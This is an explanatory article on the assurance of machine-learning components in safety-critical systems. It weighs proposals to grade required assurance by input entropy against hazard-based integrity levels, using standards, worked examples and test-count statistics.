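# Input-space entropy as a guide to how much assurance a machine-learning component needs

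## Assurance levels and the ways to measure an input space

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One example is the software that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera image. Before such a component goes into a car, a train or an aircraft, its makers have to show that it is safe enough for its use. Engineers call justified confidence that it is *assurance*. Assurance often rests on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and health services have since followed.

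Assurance is expensive. In *Assured Autonomy*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn attributed 12% of the cost of life-critical aviation software to writing the code and 88% to verifying it. For consumer software, the split is about even. Engineers therefore ration the effort by assigning assurance levels, which set how demanding development and verification must be. Some safety engineers now propose giving a learned component a stricter level when its inputs are more varied, and measuring that variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory. One such scheme is called AI-SIL. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the existing levels are based on and what "varied" means when it has to be measured.

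### How the standards set a grade

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level belongs to a safety function, such as shutting a plant down when the pressure climbs too high. Software has no level in isolation, according to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, a page of extracts from the commission's own explanations. Each level comes with a target band for failures, which the German software company itemis lists in two forms, one for functions in frequent or constant use and one for functions that a plant seldom calls on:

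| Level | Failures per hour (frequent or constant use) | Failures per demand (rare use) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The railway engineers Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give the same hourly bands in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and translate SIL 4 into one failure every 100,000 years. That figure fits only the strict end of the band. The lenient end allows one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous running.

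The level depends on the risk that the function has to control, which IEC 61508 defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Carmakers use an adaptation of this scheme, ISO 26262, and rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the dangerous driving situation occurs (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the table, which is equivalent to adding the three index numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A, while anything lower gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management. An airbag that goes off by itself is rated D, and the loss of a front or rear camera is rated B.

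Because the scales are added together, a low rating on one can cancel a high rating on another. Volpe, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, analysed the case of a car that leaves a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may lose the vehicle ahead, and the car may then run into it. Severity has the highest rating (S3), but the situation is uncommon (E2) and the driver can supposedly brake in time (C0, controllable in general, or C1). That situation therefore gets no ASIL, although the standard requires the analyst to take the worst result over all situations. Volpe was uneasy about this because analysts often have no valid statistics for exposure or controllability. In that case, it argued, the conservative course is to grade by severity alone.

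Aviation grades software by severity alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, sorts failure conditions into classes by their effects and sets a permitted probability for each class. A minor condition, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The ceiling is 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which normally means the loss of the aircraft. The same classes determine the software's design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety.

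These figures are not measured failure rates of software. Engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out, but software fails only because of mistakes in how people specified, built or used it. In the extracts that Omron reposts, the commission says that a numerical demonstration is in general possible only for random hardware failures. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed with the methods that the standard considers adequate for a SIL 3 function. ISO 26262 goes further and does not tie the risk level to failure rates at all, as Volpe noted in a separate review. So the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that Lohn sets beside ASIL D is a rough guidepost, as he points out.

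Learned components may change this, because their developers routinely measure error rates. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects aviation authorities to demand both a development assurance level and a numerical target for them. His example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Missing a sign counts as minor because the pilot is also looking. Pai divides the permitted probability among the parts of the system, which gives the network a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Such targets are hard to meet when a component handles many inputs an hour. Lohn calculates that a network classifying ten images a second must get 99.999997% of them right to have one error in a thousand hours, the target for the lowest aviation level that has one.

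None of these gradings includes the variety of the inputs. Exposure comes closest, and a manufacturer can lower it by narrowing the conditions of use, as in Lohn's example of an automated car that drives only in sunny, dry regions. But exposure is the frequency of one dangerous situation, so a car that meets a thousand different situations can have the same exposure grade for black ice as a car that meets five.

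The FAA expects longer analyses for more complex systems, but ties the rigour of development to severity. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, takes a similar approach to learned components. It classifies uses of AI by the AI's role in a safety function and by how far existing standards and methods can deal with the technology. It lists the complexity of the environment as a relevant factor, and as something to consider when deciding how much test data to collect. However, the clause on the subject describes the difficulty in words and gives no scale, so anyone who wants to grade by input variety has to supply one.

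### Why code coverage does not carry over

A tester of ordinary software can check how much of the program the tests have run. If a branch has never run, the tester knows which behaviour is unchecked. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that at least one test executes. Life-critical aviation software must meet a stricter requirement, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle ahead and the speed is above 10 km/h", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

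A neural network has hardly any branches of that kind. Its program is mostly multiplications and additions that are much the same for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute practically every line. Statement coverage would be near 100% after the first test, but the tester would have learned almost nothing, because the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post using the numerical weights that training produced. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the structure of ordinary software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which makes testing by structure efficient, but most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence.

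Kuhn concludes that MC/DC is unusable for neural networks and that testers should measure the input space directly, then check whether the system handles all of it. They could also count how many of the network's internal units the tests activate, but he considers this an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods, which use mathematical proof, so far certify only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks. Assurance therefore has to come from testing, including tests of how well the data cover the intended conditions. A deeper problem, according to the report, is that the data are the specification of a learned component, and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification always has gaps. Safety then depends on the assumption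 that the network's response between two training examples lies between the two right answers, and some learning methods satisfy this smoothness assumption poorly.

### Describing the inputs

To measure the input space, testers need to settle where it ends. The *input space* is the set of all inputs that a component could receive. The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work; standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a small operating domain for a network that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set a range of image brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way, and a shift of the piece by at most 5 millimetres. A worker could still put the piece in at 45 degrees, and the resulting photograph would be in the input space but outside the operating domain.

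An operating domain is a boundary, and by itself it gives no frequencies. Those come from the *operational profile*, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. Pai uses the profile to define the failure probability of a learned model:

failure probability = Σ 1(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x, where p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. A network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time, so the only randomness in the formula is which inputs occur. Two operators running identical networks can therefore see different failure rates if they encounter different inputs.

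To illustrate the other measures, suppose a vehicle's obstacle detector has an operating domain with three parameters: four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow), four kinds of light (day, dusk, night, glare) and eight classes of obstacle. Each combination, such as a cyclist in fog at dusk, is a *cell*, so there are 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 cells.

*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average number of bits needed to identify which cell an input came from:

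H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

where x now stands for a cell. A cell with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits each time it turns up, so rare cells cost many bits and common ones few, and H is the average over the profile. If all 128 cells are equally likely, each has probability 1/128 and the entropy is log₂ 128 = 7 bits. Seven yes-or-no questions always find the cell.

Now suppose the vehicle spends its life on one sunny test track, and a single cell (a car, clear weather, daylight) has probability 0.9. The other 127 cells share the remaining 0.1 equally, which gives each a probability of about 1 in 1,270. The common cell costs 0.15 bits and each rare one 10.3 bits, so

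H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 10.31 ≈ 1.17 bits.

By this measure, the detector's input space has shrunk to the equivalent of 2.25 equally likely cells (2 to the power 1.17). But the operating domain still has 128 cells, so a tester who wants to see the detector work in each one has as many cells to test as before.

Entropy also depends on how finely the engineer divides the domain. Splitting every cell into two equally likely halves, for instance by whether the obstacle stands left or right of centre, raises both figures by one bit, to 8 and 2.17, although the road and the detector have not changed. An entropy figure for a learned component therefore means little without the list of cells behind it, and two components can be compared only if their domains are divided by the same rule. Each cell also contains many inputs. Many different photographs show a cyclist in fog at dusk, and a correct answer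 on one is evidence about the others only if the smoothness assumption holds.

*Dimension* is another measure of size, and it does not use probabilities. The operating domain of the example has three dimensions, one per parameter, but the network's input has far more. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three values per pixel, has a raw dimension of 921,600. Very few combinations of those values look like a road. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If a camera circles one parked car on a fixed track in constant light, most of the 921,600 values change from picture to picture, but the camera's angle determines all of them, so the pictures have an intrinsic dimension of 1. For ordinary road scenes, the intrinsic dimension is much higher than 1 but usually far below the raw dimension, and researchers have to estimate it from samples.

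*Coverage*, finally, describes a dataset or a set of tests in relation to the space. It is the share of a defined set of cells, combinations or internal states that the data reach, and it depends heavily on how that set is defined. Kuhn gives an example with four yes-or-no variables and four tests. There are six ways to choose two of the variables, and any two can take four pairs of values, which makes 24 pairs in all. The four tests reach 19 of those pairs, a coverage of 79%, but only 4 of the 16 full combinations, a coverage of 25%.

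The obstacle detector has 80 pairs of values (16 of weather and light, 32 of weather and obstacle, 32 of light and obstacle). A well-chosen set of 32 tests can cover every pair but leaves 96 of the 128 cells untested. Those 96 matter only if some combination of three conditions makes the detector fail even though it can handle any two of them. Kuhn thinks such failures are a real concern, and mentions an accident report in which cameras missed street signs and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

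None of these quantities is a failure rate. Suppose the detector fails on every input in one cell and on none in the other 127. Under the even profile it fails on 1 input in 128. The test track's entropy is 1.17 bits whichever cell is bad, but the detector fails there on 90% of inputs if the bad cell is the common one and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 if it is any other.

This matters for the proposal to grade by entropy because existing grades are based on harm and its likelihood. If variety only makes a component harder to check, the obvious remedy is more testing at the same grade. Justifying a stricter grade also requires showing that components with more varied inputs fail more often, or at least that testing misses more of their faults. The two questions for the evidence are therefore whether a richer input space makes verification harder and whether it makes failure more frequent.

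## Proposals to set assurance by the complexity of the input

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes AI-SIL, a method for setting the level of assurance a component needs. In outline, an engineer rates the component's task by the entropy of its inputs and the non-determinism of its outputs, then combines this rating with the ordinary safety integrity level. AI-SIL is a research proposal, not a standard, and was presented at the workshops of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety.

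Non-determinism usually means that the same input can lead to different outputs. A network that has stopped learning is deterministic in this sense, but its task may still allow more than one acceptable output. Whether an image contains a stop sign has one right answer, but a car can pass a cyclist in many acceptable ways, and a tester needs a rule for telling these from the unacceptable ones. A rating that includes outputs can therefore reflect a difficulty that input entropy does not measure.

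An engineer could calculate the entropy rating, but the probability of each cell has to come from records of how often, for example, a cyclist appears in fog at dusk. Such records may not exist before the vehicle goes into service. Assessors could instead judge entropy by category, rating a temperature reading as low and a street scene as high. This needs no data and probably gets the extreme cases right. For cases in the middle, such as a warehouse camera, two assessors could choose different categories and would have no list of cells to settle the disagreement.

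If an engineer added the ratings for hazard and input complexity, as ISO 26262 in effect does with its own scales, a simple input space could lower a function's assurance level below what its hazard requires. A rule that allows complexity only to raise the level would avoid this.

Another risk is that a single restriction can lower the final grade twice if exposure and entropy ratings both feed into it. Lohn's carmaker, which restricts an automated car to sunny, dry regions, already gets a lower exposure rating for hazards such as black ice. The same restriction removes weather cells from the operating domain, which will usually lower the entropy too.

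A combined grade also loses information. If a SIL 2 function with rich inputs and a SIL 3 function with simple inputs get the same grade, that grade identifies a package of methods but no longer a failure target. The slides *AI and Functional Safety* (2024) have the engineer specify the integrity level and the AI class separately.

Worked examples can show that engineers can apply a scheme like AI-SIL, but not that its grades are right. To check the grades, someone would have to rate many components, test them all the same way, and see whether those with high ratings have more hidden faults.

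Even a well-validated rating would miss some safety problems. Diemert and Joyce, who co-wrote AI-SIL, later worked with Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) on software that monitors the data a robotic arm in human spaceflight sends to the ground. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* presents a safety argument for this software that covers recall and false positives. The argument also covers a risk that no measure of the data's variety would reveal, which is that operators become complacent because they trust the monitor.

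### The case for grading by hazard alone

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) takes the opposite position. Braband worked at Siemens Mobility, which makes railway systems, and Schäbe at the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, so the level of assurance the system needs depends on what happens when it behaves wrongly, not on whether it contains relays, ordinary code or a neural network.

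On this view, a nursing robot that hands out medicine or carries patients would surely need a safety integrity level (SIL), and so would an automated car. An assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it. Whether a speech recogniser needs one depends on how the system uses the words. One that only types up notes would not, even though speech is a very varied input.

Railways already grade functions in this way. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, has SIL 4 and door management has SIL 3.

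A table in IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe take this entry to cover only AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable. They see no reason to extend it to AI that performs the control function itself.

The technology does make a difference to their failure budget. A learned model is a statistical fit to data, so it will sometimes be wrong even when the hardware works perfectly, and these errors have to come out of the budget for dangerous random failures. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number. The numbers for each kind of object follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the classifier answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a threshold z. Suppose the dangerous mistake is to classify a left object as right. Its probability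 is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation for left objects, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the algorithm. The engineer has to estimate m and σ from a sample, so they replace both estimates with pessimistic bounds. Each bound has a small probability γ of being wrong, and that comes out of the budget too:

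α + 2γ = 0.05, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

The same formulas can be used to answer the black-box argument, because they show how much the evidence can vary while the target stays the same. If the engineer knew m and σ exactly, the threshold could be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With a sample of 20 left objects, the pessimistic bounds raise it to about 3.6 standard deviations, and with 1,000 objects it is about 2.1.

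A distant threshold is safe but makes the classifier less useful. Suppose the right objects have the same spread as the left ones and their mean lies four standard deviations away. The classifier with the 20-object sample would mistake about a third of the right objects for left ones, and the one with the 1,000-object sample only about 3%. Estimation also gets harder with more measurements per object. A normal distribution has two parameters to estimate for one measurement, 65 for ten and 5,150 for a hundred, so the developer needs far more data even though the hazard and the budget have not changed.

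All this assumes that the data are normally distributed. Braband and Schäbe warn that nobody can take this for granted in practice, and they pose a harder problem as a research challenge. An engineer receives a set of points in two dimensions, each labelled as one of two classes, without knowing what process produced them. The challenge is to find assumptions under which the engineer could make a safety argument that satisfies IEC 61508, and a way to check those assumptions. They conclude that if this cannot be done, at least some classes of AI algorithm are unusable for safety-related functions.

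Braband and Schäbe accept that the rules for assessing a system may depend on what is inside it, and that more flexible models need more complicated analysis. They disagree only about the SIL itself, which they hold fixed.

IEC 61508 has tables of the measures that developers should apply at each SIL, but they do not cover AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, proposes adding development steps and tables for particular kinds of AI, with measures as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software at the same SIL. This fits the division above, and input complexity could then influence what goes into the tables. A pedestrian detector might need far more test data than a vibration monitor, even if both were SIL 2.

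This works only if there are stronger methods to put in the upper rows. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that engineers of ordinary software meet a safety integrity level (SIL) by applying increasingly rigorous techniques. It is doubtful that learned components have a comparable series of techniques. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) says that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale to that degree of rigour.

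Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the typical accuracy target for AI models at 80–99%, which falls short of the railway's hazard rates. Accuracy is measured per answer and hazard rates per hour, but the gap remains large after conversion. At ten images a second, a model with 99% accuracy gives 360 wrong answers an hour. Most of these may be harmless, or the next image may correct them, but SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If no known method can close this gap, requiring a stricter grade for complex inputs amounts to banning machine learning for them.

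A long record of safe service could in principle replace the missing methods, but for SIL 4 Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. They advise developers to avoid the problem by using AI where its failure has no critical consequences, or by backing it with a simple conventional system that has the required SIL and blocks dangerous decisions.

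Lohn describes a related option in car safety, where two ASIL B components can together meet ASIL D if they are properly independent. That condition may be hard to meet with two networks trained on the same photographs, since both could fail on the same unusual scene.

### Task complexity as a source of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, want manufacturers and regulators to consider complexity directly when they decide whether to deploy an automated vehicle. They call this *systematic task complexity* and define it as the difficulty of completely modelling everything that matters about a function and the scenarios in which it operates. It can also serve as a measure of the uncertainty they expect to remain in the system.

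Some of that uncertainty is in the specification, because nobody can define safe behaviour for every situation. Some is technical, such as a network's unpredictable response to an unfamiliar event. The rest is assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid.

In Burton and McDermid's comparison, recognising traffic signs to warn the driver about the speed limit leaves less uncertainty of every kind than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city. Yet both functions could use the same camera in the same car on the same streets. Their raw inputs would then be identical, and so would any entropy calculated from the images. The difference in uncertainty comes from the task. Road authorities publish a list of traffic signs with their shapes and colours, whereas nobody can list all the ways a pedestrian can look. An entropy figure could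 capture this only if the engineer defined the cells by what matters to the task, and that is hard to specify for pedestrians.

Burton and McDermid want regulators to consider several factors that a count of inputs leaves out, including whether investigators can understand the system's behaviour after an incident and whether operators can notice growing risk during use. They also argue that in a very varied operating domain, extrapolating from good test results is less reliable and a single figure, such as accidents over time, is less informative. A car with an excellent average could still be bad at detecting cyclists at night. They therefore expect the industry to need separate acceptance criteria for different scenarios.

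If existing standards do not fit a system, the manufacturer can narrow its function or operating domain until the standards fit, or show that other measures achieve an equivalent level of risk. If neither is possible, Burton and McDermid think the regulator should prohibit the system, though they concede that this might seem draconian. In this proposal, complexity affects whether to deploy the system and which evidence to use, but it does not produce a new integrity level.

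Burton and McDermid do not supply a scale for task complexity. Regulators could require manufacturers to evaluate it against fixed criteria, but Burton and McDermid leave those criteria to future research. They expect the criteria to be relative, so that an assessor would compare a new system with a class of systems that engineers already understand well. They cite an earlier analysis of fatal accidents involving automated driving as evidence that management and regulation affect risk along with the technology, but this does not show whether complex inputs lead to more failures.

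*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) gives a more mathematical version of the argument. A component counts as acceptably safe if its failure probability under the operational profile stays below a set limit. For a task like driving, nobody knows that profile exactly, so testers instead estimate the failure rate from a finite sample, assuming that all inputs are equally likely. The difference between this estimate and the failure rate in service is the *assurance gap*.

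The gap can be large for the obstacle detector with one bad cell. Testers who sample all 128 cells evenly will estimate a failure rate of 1 in 128. On the test track, the true rate is 115 times this estimate if the bad cell is the common one, and about a tenth of the estimate if it is any other cell. The estimate is correct for a vehicle that meets every cell equally often.

So the gap is widest on the track, where the entropy is 1.17 bits, and disappears where the entropy is 7 bits. The gap comes from a wrong assumption about the operational profile, which low entropy does not prevent. Varied inputs may still widen the gap in practice, because a city's profile is harder to establish than a test track's. But in that case the engineer should rate how poorly the profile is known, and entropy is at best a rough substitute for that.

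*Addressing uncertainty* also cites earlier work in which Burton and colleagues built what the paper describes as a convincing and comprehensive safety argument for a simple learned function. They succeeded because they could determine the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. The case supports the idea that simplicity makes verification easier, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the inputs, because the researchers had chosen both a simple function and a suitable learning method.

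### Classes instead of a scale

One precedent is DO-254, the aviation standard for airborne electronic hardware, which classifies items as simple or complex according to whether they can be tested comprehensively. A circuit that responds only to the current position of four on-off switches has 16 possible inputs, and an engineer can try them all. Nobody could try every input to a network that takes a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels. A classification with only two categories would label practically every vision network complex, so engineers could not use it to decide which of two networks needs more assurance work.

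ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, has a finer classification. It offers the scheme as an example and begins with the role that the AI plays:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
| --- | --- |
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making such decisions, for instance in diagnostics |
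| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function makes no such decisions |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation |

The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. In Class II those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods to fill the gaps. In Class III no such methods are known. Parts of a single network can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run it may fall into Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

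At usage levels A1 to C, Class II technology must meet additional requirements, and there is no known way to reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. At level D, engineers can apply existing standards whatever the class. The component may keep learning in use only at level D.

The technical report has no scale for the complexity of the environment, but its introduction suggests how complexity could affect the class. If scientists understand how the main parameters are related, a model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and engineers can show that it meets safety requirements. Showing this is hard when the phenomena are too complex for a scientific model.

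Physics relates a train's stopping distance to its speed, the gradient and the grip of the rails, so an assessor can compare a learned braking model with an established one. Braband and Schäbe recommend such comparisons and mention brake curves as an example. There is no such equation for the appearance of a pedestrian. The two cases differ in whether there is an independent way to work out the right answer, which the number of possible inputs does not determine.

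Entropy grading would raise the demands on a developer step by step. Under the technical report's classification, by contrast, a developer can do extra work to assure a Class II component but has no acceptable method for a Class III component. The boundary between the two classes depends on the state of research, so a new verification technique could move a component from Class III back to Class II even if its inputs stayed the same.

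The scheme has no numerical validation, and perhaps does not need any for its original purpose. Kindermann (2023), who worked on the technical report, wrote on a mailing list that the group wanted to give AI specialists and safety specialists a common language. He added that the scheme offers no clear metric for the integrity to expect.

The role of an AI component can matter more than its inputs. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies a usage-level classification of this kind to a hydrogen monitoring design. The AI helps operators understand where leaking gas is going, while a separate emergency shutdown system runs on conventional safety logic. The AI is at level D because the shutdown works whether or not the prediction is right. A fault in the AI, or in the software that monitors it, does not affect the shutdown either.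 Both systems can receive the same input, and so have the same input entropy, but the conventional logic performs the safety function.

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models set security levels according to what a model can do, such as whether it has a dangerous capability that calls for safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see these levels as a possible counterpart to SILs and think common industry standards for them would help, despite long-standing reservations about SILs.

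### Advice to the British nuclear regulator

In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard advises Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to examine the whole system, including the AI's operators, before concentrating hazard analysis on the AI component. It also recommends human-factors work, because operators may have to supervise the AI and recognise when it has gone wrong.

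Adelard attributes the difficulty of assurance largely to missing specifications and opaque decision-making. Both make hazard analysis very hard and limit what testing can achieve, and both are separate problems from varied input. A network that monitors a single pump through a fixed camera could have a narrow input space, but if nobody has defined what an abnormal pump looks like, a tester cannot mark its outputs right or wrong.

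The consultants are also sceptical of components that keep learning in use. The developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which they think is probably infeasible in most cases. A complexity rating made before deployment might soon be out of date, since a change in the inputs is one of the main reasons to let a component keep learning.

Adelard advises that the training set should match the deployment task in the types of item it contains and their frequency, but that the test set should represent the items of concern and may have a different mix. This poses a problem for a grade based on the entropy of the operational profile. If a dangerous fault appears in one camera image in a million, its cell adds only about 0.00002 bits to the entropy. A tester guided by this figure would hardly notice the cell, although detecting that fault may be the reason for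 installing the camera.

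## What probability theory says about entropy and the number of tests

A developer who claims a failure rate has to run enough tests to support it. If the claim is about the overall failure rate in use, a component with more varied inputs does not need more tests.

### A run of tests without a failure

Suppose the obstacle detector fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in service. A tester draws one input at random from the operational profile and checks the answer. The detector passes with probability 1 − p, so it passes N independent tests in a row with probability

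(1 − p)ᴺ

The tester wants this number to be at most 5%. A detector that fails at rate p or worse would then have at most a 5% chance of getting through with a clean record, which is what people mean when they claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

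The formula doesn't depend on how many cells the operating domain has or how evenly the inputs spread over them. The tester needs 30,000 tests whether all 128 cells are equally likely and the entropy is 7 bits, or the inputs come from the sunny test track and the entropy is 1.17 bits. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one, however varied the voters are. A smaller input space reduces the number of tests only when it is small enough for the tester to try every input, as with the 16 settings of four switches.

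Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derived the same kind of formula for computer simulations of nuclear plants. They treat the simulation as a black box that turns fluctuating inputs into an output either within or outside the safe limits. The formula does not depend on the number of input variables. They calculated that, to be 95% confident that at least 99% of outputs are within the limits, an analyst needs 297 runs if none fails, 472 if one fails and 626 if two fail.

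The rule explains some figures from the debate over integrity levels. Braband and Schäbe's 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4 are 3 divided by 10⁻⁸ per hour. Pai's target for the network that reads "No Entry" signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which requires about 15,000 failure-free flights, a number an airline could collect.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they follow the operational profile and that the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A camera taking ten images a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they all show the same afternoon, and a detector that copes with the first thousand will probably cope with the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that independence is at best an approximation for successive decisions by a vehicle's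 software. They also found that a log may record a safety monitor's failure but not whether the monitor missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. Claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider even a failure rate of 10⁻³ demanding to demonstrate, because the test equipment has to reproduce the real environment and sample it accurately. More varied inputs don't change the number of tests needed, but they can make each test much harder to produce. Realistic city traffic, for example, is harder to generate than realistic thermometer readings.

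### Claims that do depend on the variety of inputs

The bound concerns the average failure rate over use, which can be low even if the detector always fails in one cell. On the test track, a detector that misses every cyclist in fog at dusk, and makes no other mistake, has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and so meets the target.

A developer who wants to rule this out has to make a claim about each cell. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of the 128 cells, with 95% confidence for each cell separately, the developer needs 128 × 30,000 = 3.84 million tests. The number of tests now grows in proportion to the number of cells, but it still does not depend on the entropy, because the tester can choose how many tests to run in each cell instead of waiting for rare cells to occur.

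Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, object that testing can probe only a fraction of the real example space in feasible time. This is a strong objection to the claim that a network will handle all examples similar to its training data, but a weak one to a claim about its failure rate, because testing a fraction of the space is enough to estimate that rate if the tester samples at random from the right profile.

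Getting the right profile is a separate problem. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe an operating domain as an operational profile without the probabilities. A vehicle's profile can change when its owner moves it to another city. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that testers could not use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

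If the engineer knows both profiles, and the mix of inputs inside each cell stays the same, there is a limit to the damage:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate × the largest ratio of new to old probability in any cell

If a detector passes 30,000 random tests on the test track and then moves to streets where all 128 cells are equally likely, each rare cell becomes about 9.9 times as common, and the supported failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The reverse move, from even sampling to the track, is worse. The common cell becomes 115 times as frequent, the same factor as in the assurance gap, and the supported failure rate rises to more than 1 in 100 even though the entropy falls. If a cell never occurred under the old profile, the ratio is infinite and the formula gives no limit. The old tests still give a limit for failures in the other cells, but the engineer has to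 allow for a detector that always fails in the new cell and add that cell's whole probability to the total.

More often the engineer has only a log of past use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) presents a method for assessing teams of language-model agents that handles this case with a statistical model called the imprecise Dirichlet model. Under this model, if m of M logged uses fall in a cell, the cell's probability lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the weight of prior opinion. With s = 2 and a log of 1,000 uses that contains no cyclist in fog at dusk, the probability of that cell could be from zero to 0.2%. If the detector always fails there, the cell alone could raise the failure rate to 20 times the target of 1 in 10,000.

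Dimension matters most when the engineer wants to argue from tested inputs to their neighbours. Put every input parameter on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a correct answer on one input guarantees correct answers in a small box around it with sides of length ε. Filling a space of d dimensions with such boxes takes about

(1/ε)ᵈ

of them. With ε = 0.1, three parameters need 1,000 tests and ten parameters need 10 billion. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels would need 10 to the power 921,600. Only the intrinsic dimension goes into the exponent if the engineer can describe the surface on which real images lie, but halving ε still multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ.

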